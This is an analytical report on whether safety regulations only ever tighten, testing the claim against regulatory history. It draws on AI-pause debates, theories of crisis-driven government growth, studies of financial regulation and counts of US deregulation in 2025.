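# Do safety regulations only tighten? Evidence from sunset clauses, adaptive regulation and deregulation, and what it implies for AI oversight

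## What does the claim that safety rules only tighten mean?

Governments limit the risks of technologies such as nuclear reactors and new medicines through laws, agency rules, permits and enforcement, which together make up a safety regime. An old complaint is that these regimes only tighten, because a scare brings new rules and nobody removes them after the scare passes. Since 2023 this complaint, here called the ratchet claim, has figured in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some critics of strict AI regulation accept that advanced AI is risky but still oppose strict controls, because they expect the controls to outlast the reasons for them. If they are right, too much caution now would do far more harm than it would if governments could correct it after a few years.

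They argue against top-down AI oversight, meaning binding government or international control over who may develop or release advanced AI, and on what terms. The most drastic proposal is a pause on building more capable systems. A pause is a moratorium, a ban that its makers say is temporary.

### The claim as critics of an AI pause make it

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write, ran a debate on pausing AI. In one contribution, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no regulation, and that have no fixed, predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below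 $25 for each subjective hour of work.

Barnett's estimate is the chance that governments impose serious restrictions and that those restrictions run long. A reader who thinks serious restrictions are only 50 percent likely would therefore have to translate his range into a 20 to 100 percent chance that such restrictions, once imposed, run long. An "indefinite" pause need not last forever. A ban with no end date would count if it delayed advanced AI by eleven years and then ended. The range is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. When a commenter took him to mean that a short pause would very likely become indefinite, Barnett denied it and called that outcome "somewhat plausible".

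Barnett described three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law outright, as many have done with human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did after 2011 with a nuclear moratorium meant to last three months. Or they could leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, as he thinks the United States has done with nuclear power. His precedents also include moratoria that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974. He objected to a long pause but not to regulation in general, and he was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for deploying powerful systems.

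The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since restated the worry in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which models how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligent AI. Many of his models favour a short pause late in development, but he lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks the danger depends on who pauses development. A leading developer that slows down by itself stops waiting when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last too long, especially if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the technology. A tightly enforced global ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development could not continue elsewhere.

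Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argued that the global government needed to enforce a global pause on AI would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny", though Belrose thought it unlikely that states would ever agree on a global pause that worked. She predicted the opposite of a ratchet for a pause in only some countries. As other countries caught up, political pressure would mount to lift the pause as soon as possible, probably too abruptly for safety.

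In *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the fear of world dictatorship silly. He argued that global treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work, and that people who dislike AI enough to support a ban would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops. He also said that most participants expected any pause to be temporary. Housing in California gave him some doubt. He suggested that people a century ago would have thought only a police state could stop Californians from building houses, but California has come close to doing so with ordinary regulation.

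David Manheim, who had argued for international controls in the debate, was mostly convinced afterward that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But Astral Codex Ten quotes him as not convinced that a policy "agreed to be irrelevant" would stay in place indefinitely. His reply works if people come to agree that the danger has passed, but Barnett is worried about a world in which they never agree.

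The research group AI Impacts gave a different answer in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), arguing that regulation can stop progress in one industry while the rest of society carries on as before, with American nuclear power as the leading example. This weakens Belrose's objection and strengthens Barnett's, since an indefinite pause is easier to reach if ordinary agencies can bring one about. AI Impacts also reported that Barnett thought existing institutions might sustain a pause of 50 years but not one of 1,000, and noted that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. Writers have therefore used "permanent" for periods ranging from a little over a decade to 1,000 years.

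People can oppose an AI pause without arguing that it would become permanent. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht opposes one on safety grounds and doubts that the idea will stay popular.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that safety rules only tighten may mean any of three things, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

The strict version of the claim is that safety regimes never loosen. One case is enough to refute it, provided that a government deliberately weakened a rule against a physical or technological risk, the change took effect, and no equally strict rule replaced it. Few careful writers hold this version. Barnett does not, since his own list includes moratoria that were lifted, although the 1974 moratorium was a voluntary agreement and is therefore weak evidence of what governments do with binding rules.

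In the tendency version of the claim, regimes do loosen, but less often or by less than they tighten. No single case can settle this. Testing it requires counting how many times governments tightened and loosened a body of rules over some period, and measuring how far each change went. Loosening that matched tightening in both number and size would refute the claim. Size is harder to measure than number, but a count alone can mislead, because repealing one major statute can outweigh a hundred small additions.

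The lock-in version holds that once a regime passes a certain strictness, no government can undo it. Repealing a speed limit has no bearing on this claim, but a country that dismantled a regime that had stopped a technology, or nearly stopped it, would count against it. If the threshold is left vague, defenders of the claim can dismiss every counterexample by saying that the regime was not strict enough. Barnett's conditions offer a usable threshold: restrictions with no end date that hold a technology back for more than ten years.

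Survival alone does not prove lock-in either. A ban may last because nobody can remove it or because most people still want it, and the two cases look alike for decades. A better test is whether a ban stays in force after it has lost its support or its original reason has gone, since something other than agreement is then keeping it in place.

The lock-in version matters most for AI, because Barnett and Bostrom fear one very strict regime that stays in place. It does not follow from the tendency version, since a rulebook could grow every year and still contain only rules that a determined legislature could repeal. Lock-in could also occur without the tendency, if most rules loosened as often as they tightened but a few extreme ones stayed in place.

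### How governments make rules and undo them

How hard a rule is to remove depends first on its legal form. In the United States three forms matter most.

A statute is a law that the legislature passes. Repealing it takes another statute, which needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a law can change. Repealing a statute requires the agreement of several veto players, which protects bad laws as well as good ones.

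An agency rule is a binding regulation that a body such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues under statutory authority. The agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments on it before issuing the final rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* explains that the same requirements generally apply when an agency amends or repeals a rule. Repealing a rule therefore involves about as much formal procedure as issuing one.

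Congress can overturn an agency's rule by ordinary law or, as the Congressional Research Service notes, forbid the agency to spend money on implementing it. It can also use the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a fast-track procedure for cancelling new rules. Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, the president signs it, and the agency may not issue a similar rule unless new legislation authorises it, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. The procedure can tighten or loosen regulation, because Congress can cancel new rules that loosen older ones as well as new rules that tighten them. Congress and the president had used it against 20 rules by the end of June 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act under the Trump administration*, and President Trump signed 22 more resolutions in 2025, up to 11 December.

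An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. But an agency must go through notice and comment again before it can repeal or revise a regulation already in effect, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Reach of the Congressional Review Act*.

Fast measures therefore tend to be easier to revoke than slow ones. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, finds this pattern in the ways people can challenge AI decisions. Administrative ones came quickly but could be revoked, while statutory ones came slowly and lasted. A measure that is easy to revoke may still survive, however. The same study counts executive action on visibility as both fast and persistent across administrations.

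### What counts as loosening

A regulatory regime can loosen in several ways, of which repeal is the most visible. A rollback is any deliberate weakening of a rule, whether by repeal, amendment, narrower scope, delay or exemption. A lapse occurs when a rule ends because nobody renewed it in time. Policy drift occurs when changes in technology, budgets or enforcement weaken a rule whose text stays the same. Counting the rules in force would reveal repeals and lapses, but not policy drift or amendments that weaken a rule.

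| Way of loosening | What happens | Does a count of rules show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The government removes the rule | Yes |
| Amendment | The rule stays but demands less | No |
| Narrower scope | The rule covers fewer products or firms | No |
| Delay | Duties start later than the law first required | No |
| Exemption | Some parties no longer have to comply | No; the added text can look like growth |
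| Weaker enforcement | Inspectors check less or penalise less | No |
| Lapse | The rule reaches its end date without renewal | Yes, if the count drops expired rules |

*Between Niti and Nyaya* reports that an amending regulation delayed the EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. It also says that Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act "lapsed" in January 2025, but parliament had never passed the bill, so no rule ended.

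Strict text can also leave practice unchanged. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns of "symbolic compliance", in which firms set up the committees and paperwork a regulator expects without altering the risk. A rule can also tighten without any change to its text when circumstances change. For example, a fixed limit on the computing power a developer may use without a licence will apply to more developers every year as computing gets cheaper.

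Lawmakers have two main devices for keeping a rule from lasting longer than it is needed. One is a sunset clause, which ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless somebody renews it, whereas an ordinary rule stays in force until somebody repeals it. Barnett's definition requires that there be no fixed end date, so a pause with a real sunset clause could meet it only through his second route, extension.

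Adaptive regulation is designed to be revised as evidence arrives. The AI Act has some adaptive features, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* cites its updateable annexes and delegated acts as examples. Through a delegated act, the European Commission can change specified parts of a law without a full new legislative procedure. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends tying reviews to thresholds of risk and capability. A more demanding form, planned adaptation, combines a prior commitment to re-examine a rule with an organised effort to gather new evidence for that review. All of these devices can be used to tighten rules as easily as to loosen them.

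### Why price deregulation is the wrong counterexample

The best-known deregulations concern economic regulation, which controls prices, routes and entry to a market. In 1978 the United States Congress voted to phase out federal control of airline fares and routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had exercised that control, closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots throughout. Airline deregulation therefore shows that regulation can end, but it is not evidence against the claim that safety rules only tighten.

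Deregulating airfares also differs politically from relaxing safety rules. Legislators who vote to deregulate fares can expect cheaper tickets within a few years, and if the policy disappoints, the loss is mostly money. If they relax an aircraft inspection rule instead, airlines save money that few voters will notice, and the legislators risk being blamed for the next crash. The ratchet claim is based on legislators getting little credit for loosening a rule and risking blame for a disaster, so only cases with those incentives can count against it.

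Requiring AI developers to hold a licence would control both a risk and entry to a market, and would probably benefit established firms. The requirement counts as safety regulation if its purpose is to limit harm, but the firms it shelters from competition may defend it for reasons unrelated to safety.

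## Why might rules be easier to add than to remove?

Removing a rule takes about as much formal procedure as making one, so safety rules can pile up only if people in government use that procedure more readily to tighten than to loosen. Several theories explain why they might, and others predict the opposite. Most of the research behind these theories concerns wars, depressions and banks rather than dangerous technologies.

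### How crises enlarge government

The best-known account is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs examined the growth of the American federal government in the twentieth century, especially during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Higgs described five stages. Government grows at its normal rate before a crisis, expands suddenly when the crisis comes, and holds its new powers for a time. It then gives up some of them, and resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

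Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and would reach 110 in ten years without a crisis. A war raises it to 150, and by the tenth year it has fallen to 125. That is 25 points below the peak but still 15 points higher than it would have been without the war. Higgs's ratchet requires the gap between the two paths to last indefinitely, because if it closed, the war's effect would have been only temporary. Because Higgs expected real loosening after a crisis, his theory supports the tendency version of the ratchet claim and contradicts the strict version.

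Higgs gave separate explanations for why government expands in a crisis and why it only partly retreats afterward. In a crisis the public wants fast action, and officials prefer measures whose costs are hard to see. For example, a government that conscripts soldiers avoids raising the taxes it would need to attract volunteers. Once the crisis is over, agencies and the groups they serve resist cuts. Higgs thought this resistance only partly explained the incomplete retreat, and that public opinion also changed. People who have lived under emergency controls find that the worst predictions about the controls were wrong, officials get better at running them, and some people build careers on them.

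Economists who tested the theory got conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, found apparent ratchets in American federal spending after the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for how closely each year's figure tends to resemble the last, Holcombe clearly identified only those of the First World War and the Depression. Both coincided with a lasting rise in the growth rate of spending early in the twentieth century, which a theory of temporary shocks does not explain.

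Higgs complained in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that economists had mistaken his theory for one only about spending. O'Reilly and Powell (2015) came closer to what he meant in *War and the growth of government*, which studied all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently widened the scope of government regulation but did not systematically change the size of government.

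The evidence on financial crises is weaker. *Crises and government* (2016) followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found mostly no significant effect on the size or scope of government. Ten years after inflation and currency crises, countries had less regulation than before. *Crisis facilitates policy change, not liberalization* found that banking, domestic debt and inflation crises reduced economic freedom in 69 countries between 2000 and 2010. The two results on inflation conflict less than they seem to, because indexes of economic freedom usually include price stability. High inflation therefore lowers a country's score even if its government writes no new rules.

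Higgs's theory therefore has some support for wars but little for financial crises, and reactor accidents and drug scandals are not very similar to either.

### Blame for harm and credit for benefits

A regulator who approves a dangerous medicine can expect angry families and a public inquiry, but one who refuses a useful medicine hears from almost nobody, because the patients it would have helped rarely know what they missed.

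If a product has a 5 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 95 percent chance of bringing 10 units of benefit, its expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so permitting it benefits society on average. But if the regulator bears all the blame for the harm and gets credit for only a quarter of the benefit, the expected value to the regulator is 0.95 × 2.5 − 0.05 × 100, or about −2.6, so it keeps the product off the market.

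The same arithmetic shows that this kind of blame only partly explains a ratchet. Society gains from the product whenever the chance of harm is below about 9.1 percent, but the regulator will permit it only below about 2.4 percent. If new evidence lowered the estimated risk from 5 percent to 2 percent, the regulator would lift a ban. Such blame therefore makes rules too strict and slow to loosen, but it does not make them permanent. It also does not make them tighten year after year, unless people blame a regulator more for lifting a rule than for never having imposed it. They may well do so, since lifting a rule is a recorded decision with somebody's name on it.

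Regulators can also fear blame for acting too soon. Harris's *Environmental Policy Making*, an essay on whether agencies should act or wait for more information, mainly criticizes them for waiting too long. One reason they wait is that an agency that imposes a mistaken ban can lose the credibility it needs to enforce later ones. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil, grain and fruit, in 1977, when there was already evidence that it caused cancer in animals. The agency did not suspend its use on soil until 1983 or on grain until 1984.

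Regulators' beliefs may also matter more than their reputations. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared American reforms in banking and asset management between 2008 and 2018. Both sets of reforms followed the same financial crisis, but their strictness differed between the sectors and changed over time. James attributes this to an interaction between reputation and regulators' ideas about what financial regulation is for.

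### Firms that have already paid

Regulated firms are the most obvious lobby for repeal, but they may lose interest once they have paid to comply. Suppose a rule requires equipment that costs 100 to install and 5 a year to run. Before the rule passes, a firm can save both costs by defeating it. Once it has installed the equipment, repeal saves only 5 a year and lets new competitors enter without spending the 100. If keeping competitors out is worth more than 5 a year, the firm will want the rule to stay.

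Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, argues that this happens in banking, where large banks can spread the cost of compliance over more business than small ones can. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said in an interview that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

Money already spent can also stop governments from adding rules. Harris describes how American carmakers announced in the late 1970s that they would convert a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel, which would have raised the public's exposure to diesel particulates an estimated 1,000-fold. The conversion required billions of dollars, and carmakers had a reason to invest quickly, because the more they spent, the more costly a strict emission limit would become. The EPA set a limit of 0.6 grams per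 mile while the evidence on human cancer was still thin, partly to avoid more drastic steps later. Few people ended up buying diesel cars.

The EPA waited to restrict the pesticide ethylene dibromide. By 1984, American grain stocks were worth $29 billion, and probably more than half of stored grain and grain products contained detectable residues. The EPA suspended further use on grain but left the contaminated food on sale. Sunk costs make it harder to remove whatever came first, whether that is a rule or a hazard.

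### Bans that prevent the evidence against them

A ban can outlast its justification because it prevents the experience that would show it to be unnecessary. Suppose a regulator estimates that each use of a product has a 5 percent chance of causing harm, and bans it. People stop using the product, so the estimate stays at 5 percent. If the regulator had instead allowed 100 monitored uses and seen no harm, it would have had good reason to lower the estimate, because with a true risk of 5 percent, 100 harmless uses in a row would occur only about 0.6 percent of the time.

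A partial restriction lets regulators keep learning about a product's risks. In 1985 the EPA became concerned that cyanazine, a herbicide that American farmers used mainly on corn, was getting into groundwater. It required labels telling farmers not to spray on highly permeable soils or where the water table was close to the surface, and it made the manufacturers monitor the water. Samples from 200 wells in vulnerable areas contained no detectable residues, and in early 1988 the agency lifted the spraying restriction, as Harris recounts. A groundwater advisory stayed on the label, and cyanazine remained a restricted product because it had caused birth defects in laboratory animals. Even so, the agency loosened a safety rule within three years, based on evidence it could collect only because farmers were still using the chemical.

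Cyanazine was also an easy case. Farmers had close substitutes, and the protective equipment that the EPA required was useful for other chemicals too, so nobody had much money tied up in the rule. Harris recommends small early restrictions that are easy to reverse and produce information, but concedes that the evidence for this approach is largely anecdotal.

Higgs noticed something similar in wartime economies, where officials kept improving their controls while people more or less stopped learning how to make markets work better. The stricter and broader a ban is, the worse this problem gets, so it matters most to the lock-in version of the claim. A country that bans a technology can still learn from countries that permit it. A worldwide ban of the kind Bostrom fears would remove that source, leaving only theory and whatever research the ban allowed.

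### Fading attention, capture and rivalry

Other pressures push governments to loosen rules. Public alarm fades after a disaster, while the people who want weaker rules usually keep lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A bank that would save millions under a weaker rule will pay for lobbyists, but few members of the public will organise over a slightly higher risk of a financial crash.

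Lobbying can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A captured regulator may relax the rules on how existing firms behave, but it may also keep strict rules that shut out competitors, so capture can make rules easier or harder to remove.

Organised interests can also stop rules from being adopted. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* argues that the people who would gain from new financial regulation are scattered and may not know they would benefit, while most voters find the subject remote. On this argument, major laws that raise costs for existing firms seldom pass without a scandal or a crisis.

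Rivalry between jurisdictions weakens rules because firms can move to places that regulate less, and governments do not want to lose them. Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which introduced new rules for swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange future payments. According to Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, American banks avoided some of these rules by trading through foreign subsidiaries. The responsible agency said it had no jurisdiction over such trades if the parent bank did not guarantee them. The rules therefore covered less and less of the market, a process known as policy drift. Rivalry has less effect when the danger is tied to a place, because a company can book a trade abroad far more easily than it can move a nuclear plant away from its customers.

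### Coffee and Romano on financial law

Two American law professors, John Coffee and Roberta Romano, have studied what happens to financial laws after a crisis and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Legislators who loosen banking law risk blame for the next disaster, so it is a closer comparison than airfare rules, though it is not safety regulation as this report uses the term.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, argues that financial regulation rises and falls in a "Regulatory Sine Curve", which he explains with Olson's theory of collective action. Investors are too scattered to organise, except when a crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise them. Congress then passes a reform, but public interest fades and the financial industry regains its advantage. Agencies implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut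 it back.

In the 2018 essay, Coffee traces the cycle back to the Bubble Act of 1720, a British ban on forming joint-stock companies without a royal charter. The South Sea Company, whose shares were at the centre of that year's boom and crash, supported the ban to get rid of competitors. The ban lasted until industrialists and railway promoters needed to raise large amounts of capital. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept commercial banks out of underwriting securities, stayed largely intact for about half a century. The Federal Reserve loosened it in the 1980s, and Congress repealed it in 1999.

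Congress and regulators cut back Dodd-Frank much faster. By mid-2018 regulators had relaxed the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account, and had never adopted the planned limits on incentive pay. Congress had raised the size at which a bank faces especially close regulation from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was probably too low and the new one perhaps too high.

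These cases count against the strict version of the ratchet claim, at least in finance, but they should only partly reassure critics of an AI pause. Barnett's threshold for an indefinite pause is ten years, and two of Coffee's three main examples lasted far longer. Even Dodd-Frank was not fully undone, since Coffee judged the surviving rules clearly better than those before the crisis. This matches the pattern Higgs described, in which a government retreats only part of the way.

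Coffee also explains why Dodd-Frank had weaker defenders than the laws of the 1930s. Voters did not understand the risk it addressed and saw no clear villain, and loosening the law promised them easier credit. By contrast, he thinks nobody could have campaigned to repeal mutual fund regulation after Bernard Madoff's fraud. Safety disasters often have identifiable victims and an obvious cause, so the rules that follow them may last longer than Dodd-Frank.

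Romano argues that regulation accumulates, rather than moving in a cycle as Coffee describes. Under her "iron law", Congress always legislates after a financial crisis and adds new regulation on top of the old. An earlier essay, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes the result as a "one-way regulatory ratchet". In the 2024 paper, however, Romano accepts that regulators revise rules and that laws passed in normal times occasionally reduce regulation a little. This position is closer to the tendency version of the claim than to the strict one.

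Romano tested the theory on 25 important banking statutes passed between 1927 and 2010. She classed ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end. The crisis laws averaged 1,220 restrictive words, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", compared with 339 for the other fifteen. They also had nearly three times as many conditional terms, such as "unless" and "except", which she uses as a measure of complexity. The number of restrictive words in federal banking regulations rose from 1915 to 2015 with only a few short dips, the largest in the late 1990s. She concludes that this record does not fit Coffee's curve, although one of the three crises had considerably less effect than the others.

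Romano gives several reasons why such rules are hard to remove. Any of several committees and votes can stop a repeal bill, and legislators with little time would rather work on new problems than on ones they think they have solved. Regulators tend to favour the status quo. But she cites the International Monetary Fund's point that the costs of tighter financial policy are immediate and the benefits come later, which biases regulators toward inaction. That bias would slow tightening as well as loosening.

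*Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"* (Trebbi, 2024) argues that word counts are a poor measure of strictness. Trebbi compared a word count with an index of compliance costs for the oil and gas industry, which the government deregulated in 2005 and regulated more heavily after the BP oil spill of 2010, and concluded that the word count could not distinguish deregulation from regulation. He also objected that three crises are too few to establish an iron law. A broader definition that includes currency and inflation crises yields twelve, which cover 32 of the 102 years from 1915 to 2016. A burst of new rules may also reflect what legislators learned from a crisis rather than panic.

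Romano acknowledges that a deregulatory law can be long and a restrictive one short. She defends using word counts because they correlate positively overall with the compliance-cost index, which does not go back far enough to cover a century of banking law. Her evidence shows convincingly that the text of banking rules has accumulated, but it shows much less about how tightly those rules bind. Coffee's examples do address that question, though he chose them to illustrate a cycle. Both could be right if exemptions and weak enforcement made the rules less binding while the rulebook grew.

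Romano and Coffee would still disagree about the remedy. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) describes Romano's proposal that crisis laws and their implementing regulations should expire after five or six years. A panel of independent experts would then assess how well they had worked against criteria Congress set in the original law. If Coffee is right that public attention fades, they would expire just when the public had stopped watching and the industry's lobbyists faced the least resistance.

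### Veto players and a temporary scare

Romano's argument about committees and votes is an argument about veto players, and a simple model shows how much they can explain.

Suppose two players must agree on any change to a rule whose strictness runs from 0 to 100. One wants it as close as possible to 40, the other as close as possible to 60, and it now stands at 50. Any change would move it further from what one of them wants, so it stays at 50.

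A crisis then moves their preferred levels to 70 and 90. Both now find 50 too lax, and they settle on 75. Later the alarm passes and their views return to 40 and 60. Both now find 75 too strict, so they will agree to loosen the rule, but how far it falls depends on who makes the proposal. The stricter player proposes 60, and the laxer one accepts because 60 is closer to 40 than 75 is. If the laxer player proposes instead, the rule can fall to about 45, because the stricter player will accept any level less than 15 points from 60.

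| Situation | Preferred levels | Strictness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 40 and 60 | 50 |
| During the crisis | 70 and 90 | 75 |
| Afterward, stricter player proposes | 40 and 60 | 60 |
| Afterward, laxer player proposes | 40 and 60 | About 45 |
| Afterward, one player stays alarmed | 40 and 80 | 75 |

The temporary scare leaves the rule either 10 points stricter or about 5 points laxer than before. Temporary complacency has the same effect in reverse. If the players' preferred levels fell to 10 and 30, they might settle on 25. Once their views returned to normal, the rule would rise to 40 if the laxer player proposed the change or to about 55 if the stricter one did. Veto points obstruct change in both directions, so they don't produce a ratchet unless tightening and loosening differ in some other way.

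Coffee finds a similar pattern in financial reform after 2008, when Europe, whose political system is more fragmented than America's, was slower both to pass reforms and to undo them.

One possible reason is that, as Higgs argues, views do not fully return to where they were before a crisis. If one player still prefers 80 after the crisis, the rule stays at 75 even though the other wants 40, because the first player would block any cut that moved it further from 80. A crisis law can also create new veto players, such as an agency or an industry with allies on the right committee. Courts that review repeals can also be veto players.

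Scarce attention can produce a ratchet even if everyone's views return to normal after a crisis. Suppose that in ordinary times neither player will reopen a law for a gain of less than 20 points, but in a crisis the public insists that they act. The rule rises to 75 during the crisis. Afterward, the stricter player again prefers 60 and could gain at most 15 points from a new law, so the rule stays at 75 even though both players would like it lower. It would come down if something made the subject urgent again, such as a sharp rise in the cost of complying or an election that moved the stricter player's preferred level to 55 or below.

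The model leaves out exemptions and weaker enforcement, which an agency head can bring about without asking either player.

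## Do rulebooks shrink as well as grow?

Higgs and Romano expect rules to accumulate, while Coffee expects them to rise and fall. Counting should help decide between these views, but researchers disagree about what to count. Some count policies and others count words or pages, while governments that want to show progress count "actions". In the United States in 2025, some of these measures moved in opposite directions.

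### Four decades of additions

The longest international counts come from political scientists who study "policy accumulation". *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) reports that democracies keep producing policies faster than they end them.

This research group defines a policy as one instrument applied to one target. A country with an emission standard for carbon dioxide from industrial plants has one policy, and if it also taxes those emissions, it has two. *Testing theories of policy growth* (2024) counts such policies in the environmental law of 21 rich democracies. The average country had 40 in 1976 and 115 in 2020, a net gain of about 1.7 a year. In 2020, Japan had 46, while France had 230.

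The number of policies can grow without the policies becoming stricter. A subsidy for clean boilers counts as much as a ban on dirty ones, and loosening an emission limit doesn't change the count. The paper mentions that policies on moral questions have become both more numerous and more permissive.

It also tests the argument about veto players. Countries with many veto points were more likely to add soft measures such as subsidies and voluntary schemes, but no more likely to add hard ones such as standards, bans and taxes. A plausible reason is that people who can block a law ask for benefits in return for their support. Close ties between government and organised interests were a better predictor of growth, and predicted it for both kinds of measure.

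Net totals don't show how often governments remove policies. In *Do parties matter for policy accumulation?*, Fernández‐I‐Marín, Knill and Steinebach (2023) give enough detail for a rough estimate, although they studied pensions, unemployment benefits and child benefits, not safety. They followed 22 countries from 1976 to 2005 and estimated hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance that something happens during a year, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 laws are in force in January and the legislature repeals two by December, the hazard of repeal is 2 percent. At that rate, about 55 would remain after 30 years.

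In a typical year, each country had about 100 pairs of target and instrument that it could have adopted but had not. Countries adopted about 0.27 percent of these pairs a year, or roughly eight per country over the whole period. But the average stock of policies grew by only about six, from 10 to 16, so countries must have removed about two each, or one for every four they added. This ratio is approximate because the published totals are rounded.

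On the same figures, an existing policy had about a 0.5 percent chance of being removed each year. This was higher than the chance that any single opening would lead to a new policy, but the stock still grew because there were so many more openings than policies. A rulebook can therefore grow even if no rule in it is permanent. Removal was still rare, and at that rate about 86 of 100 policies would survive 30 years.

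Left-wing and right-wing governments added social policies at about the same rate. Right-wing governments were more likely to add waiting periods, which make people wait before they can claim a benefit, so some of the policies they added cut benefits.

An index of strictness avoids some of these problems. Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries*, scored climate and air pollution policies in 40 countries from 1990 to 2020. They begin by observing that countries are making these policies stricter. But their updated index also gives points for supporting clean technology, so a government can raise its score by subsidizing research, without restricting anyone.

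*Beyond Deregulation* (Eisner, 2015) describes how the United States removed long-standing economic controls on transport, finance, energy and communications, mainly in the late 1970s and 1980s, but kept the environmental and workplace safety laws it had passed a few years earlier.

### Europe and the United States compared

People who argue about precaution tend to pick famous cases. To avoid this, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues listed 2,878 risks from published studies and drew 100 at random for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if they judged Europe's regulation stricter, −1 if they judged the United States' stricter, and 0 for a tie.

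The average score was close to zero. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, and by 2004 Europe's average lead was less than 0.1 points. In 2017 the IRGC, which studies risk governance, compared rules on food, cars, chemicals and medicines and also found that European regulation was not generally stricter.

These scores cannot show whether regulation tightened over time. If Europe and the United States had both loosened their rules equally, the scores would not have moved. A shift toward Europe could mean that Europe tightened its rules or that the United States loosened its own. Hammitt and colleagues also judged rules by their text and ignored compliance.

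Even the text of rules can be hard to rank by strictness. American law let ozone exceed its limit once a year, while European law set a lower limit but allowed 26 exceedances. A good test of whether safety regulations tend to tighten would use the same kind of random sample but compare each country's rules with its own earlier ones.

### The American rulebook since January 2025

RegData, a database of American federal regulation, counts restrictions, the same kind of words that Romano counted in banking law. McLaughlin's *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office has relied on it in part, and presents a similar count for the first year of President Trump's second term. The number of restrictions in the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules in force, fell by 9,751, or 0.87 percent, to about 1.1 million. If it kept falling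 by 0.87 percent a year, it would take about 80 years to halve.

The number of pages in the code rose 1.3 percent in a year to 190,627, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for deregulation. Page counts are the weaker measure, because an exemption adds text but loosens a rule.

In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which tells agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agency rules, keeps the official count. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones in the administration's first eight months, a ratio of 129 to 1. But OIRA counts any final action that reduces costs as deregulatory, while it counts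 an action as regulatory only if it imposes costs and qualifies as "significant".

Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the code. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) identifies the other 428 as guidance documents, policy letters and internal papers, and finds that most of the 218 concerned programmes that were already obsolete. The Department of Agriculture, for example, took credit for deleting tobacco rules more than 20 years after Congress ended the programmes they belonged to.

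OIRA's estimate of $211.8 billion in savings has similar problems. The Treasury accounted for 61 percent of it without changing any regulations, mostly by declaring old tax guidance obsolete. The Department of Homeland Security's $47.7 billion included savings from repealing security standards for chemical plants, but those standards had already lapsed in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind them expire. The lapse did end a working safety regime, but the executive order didn't cause it.

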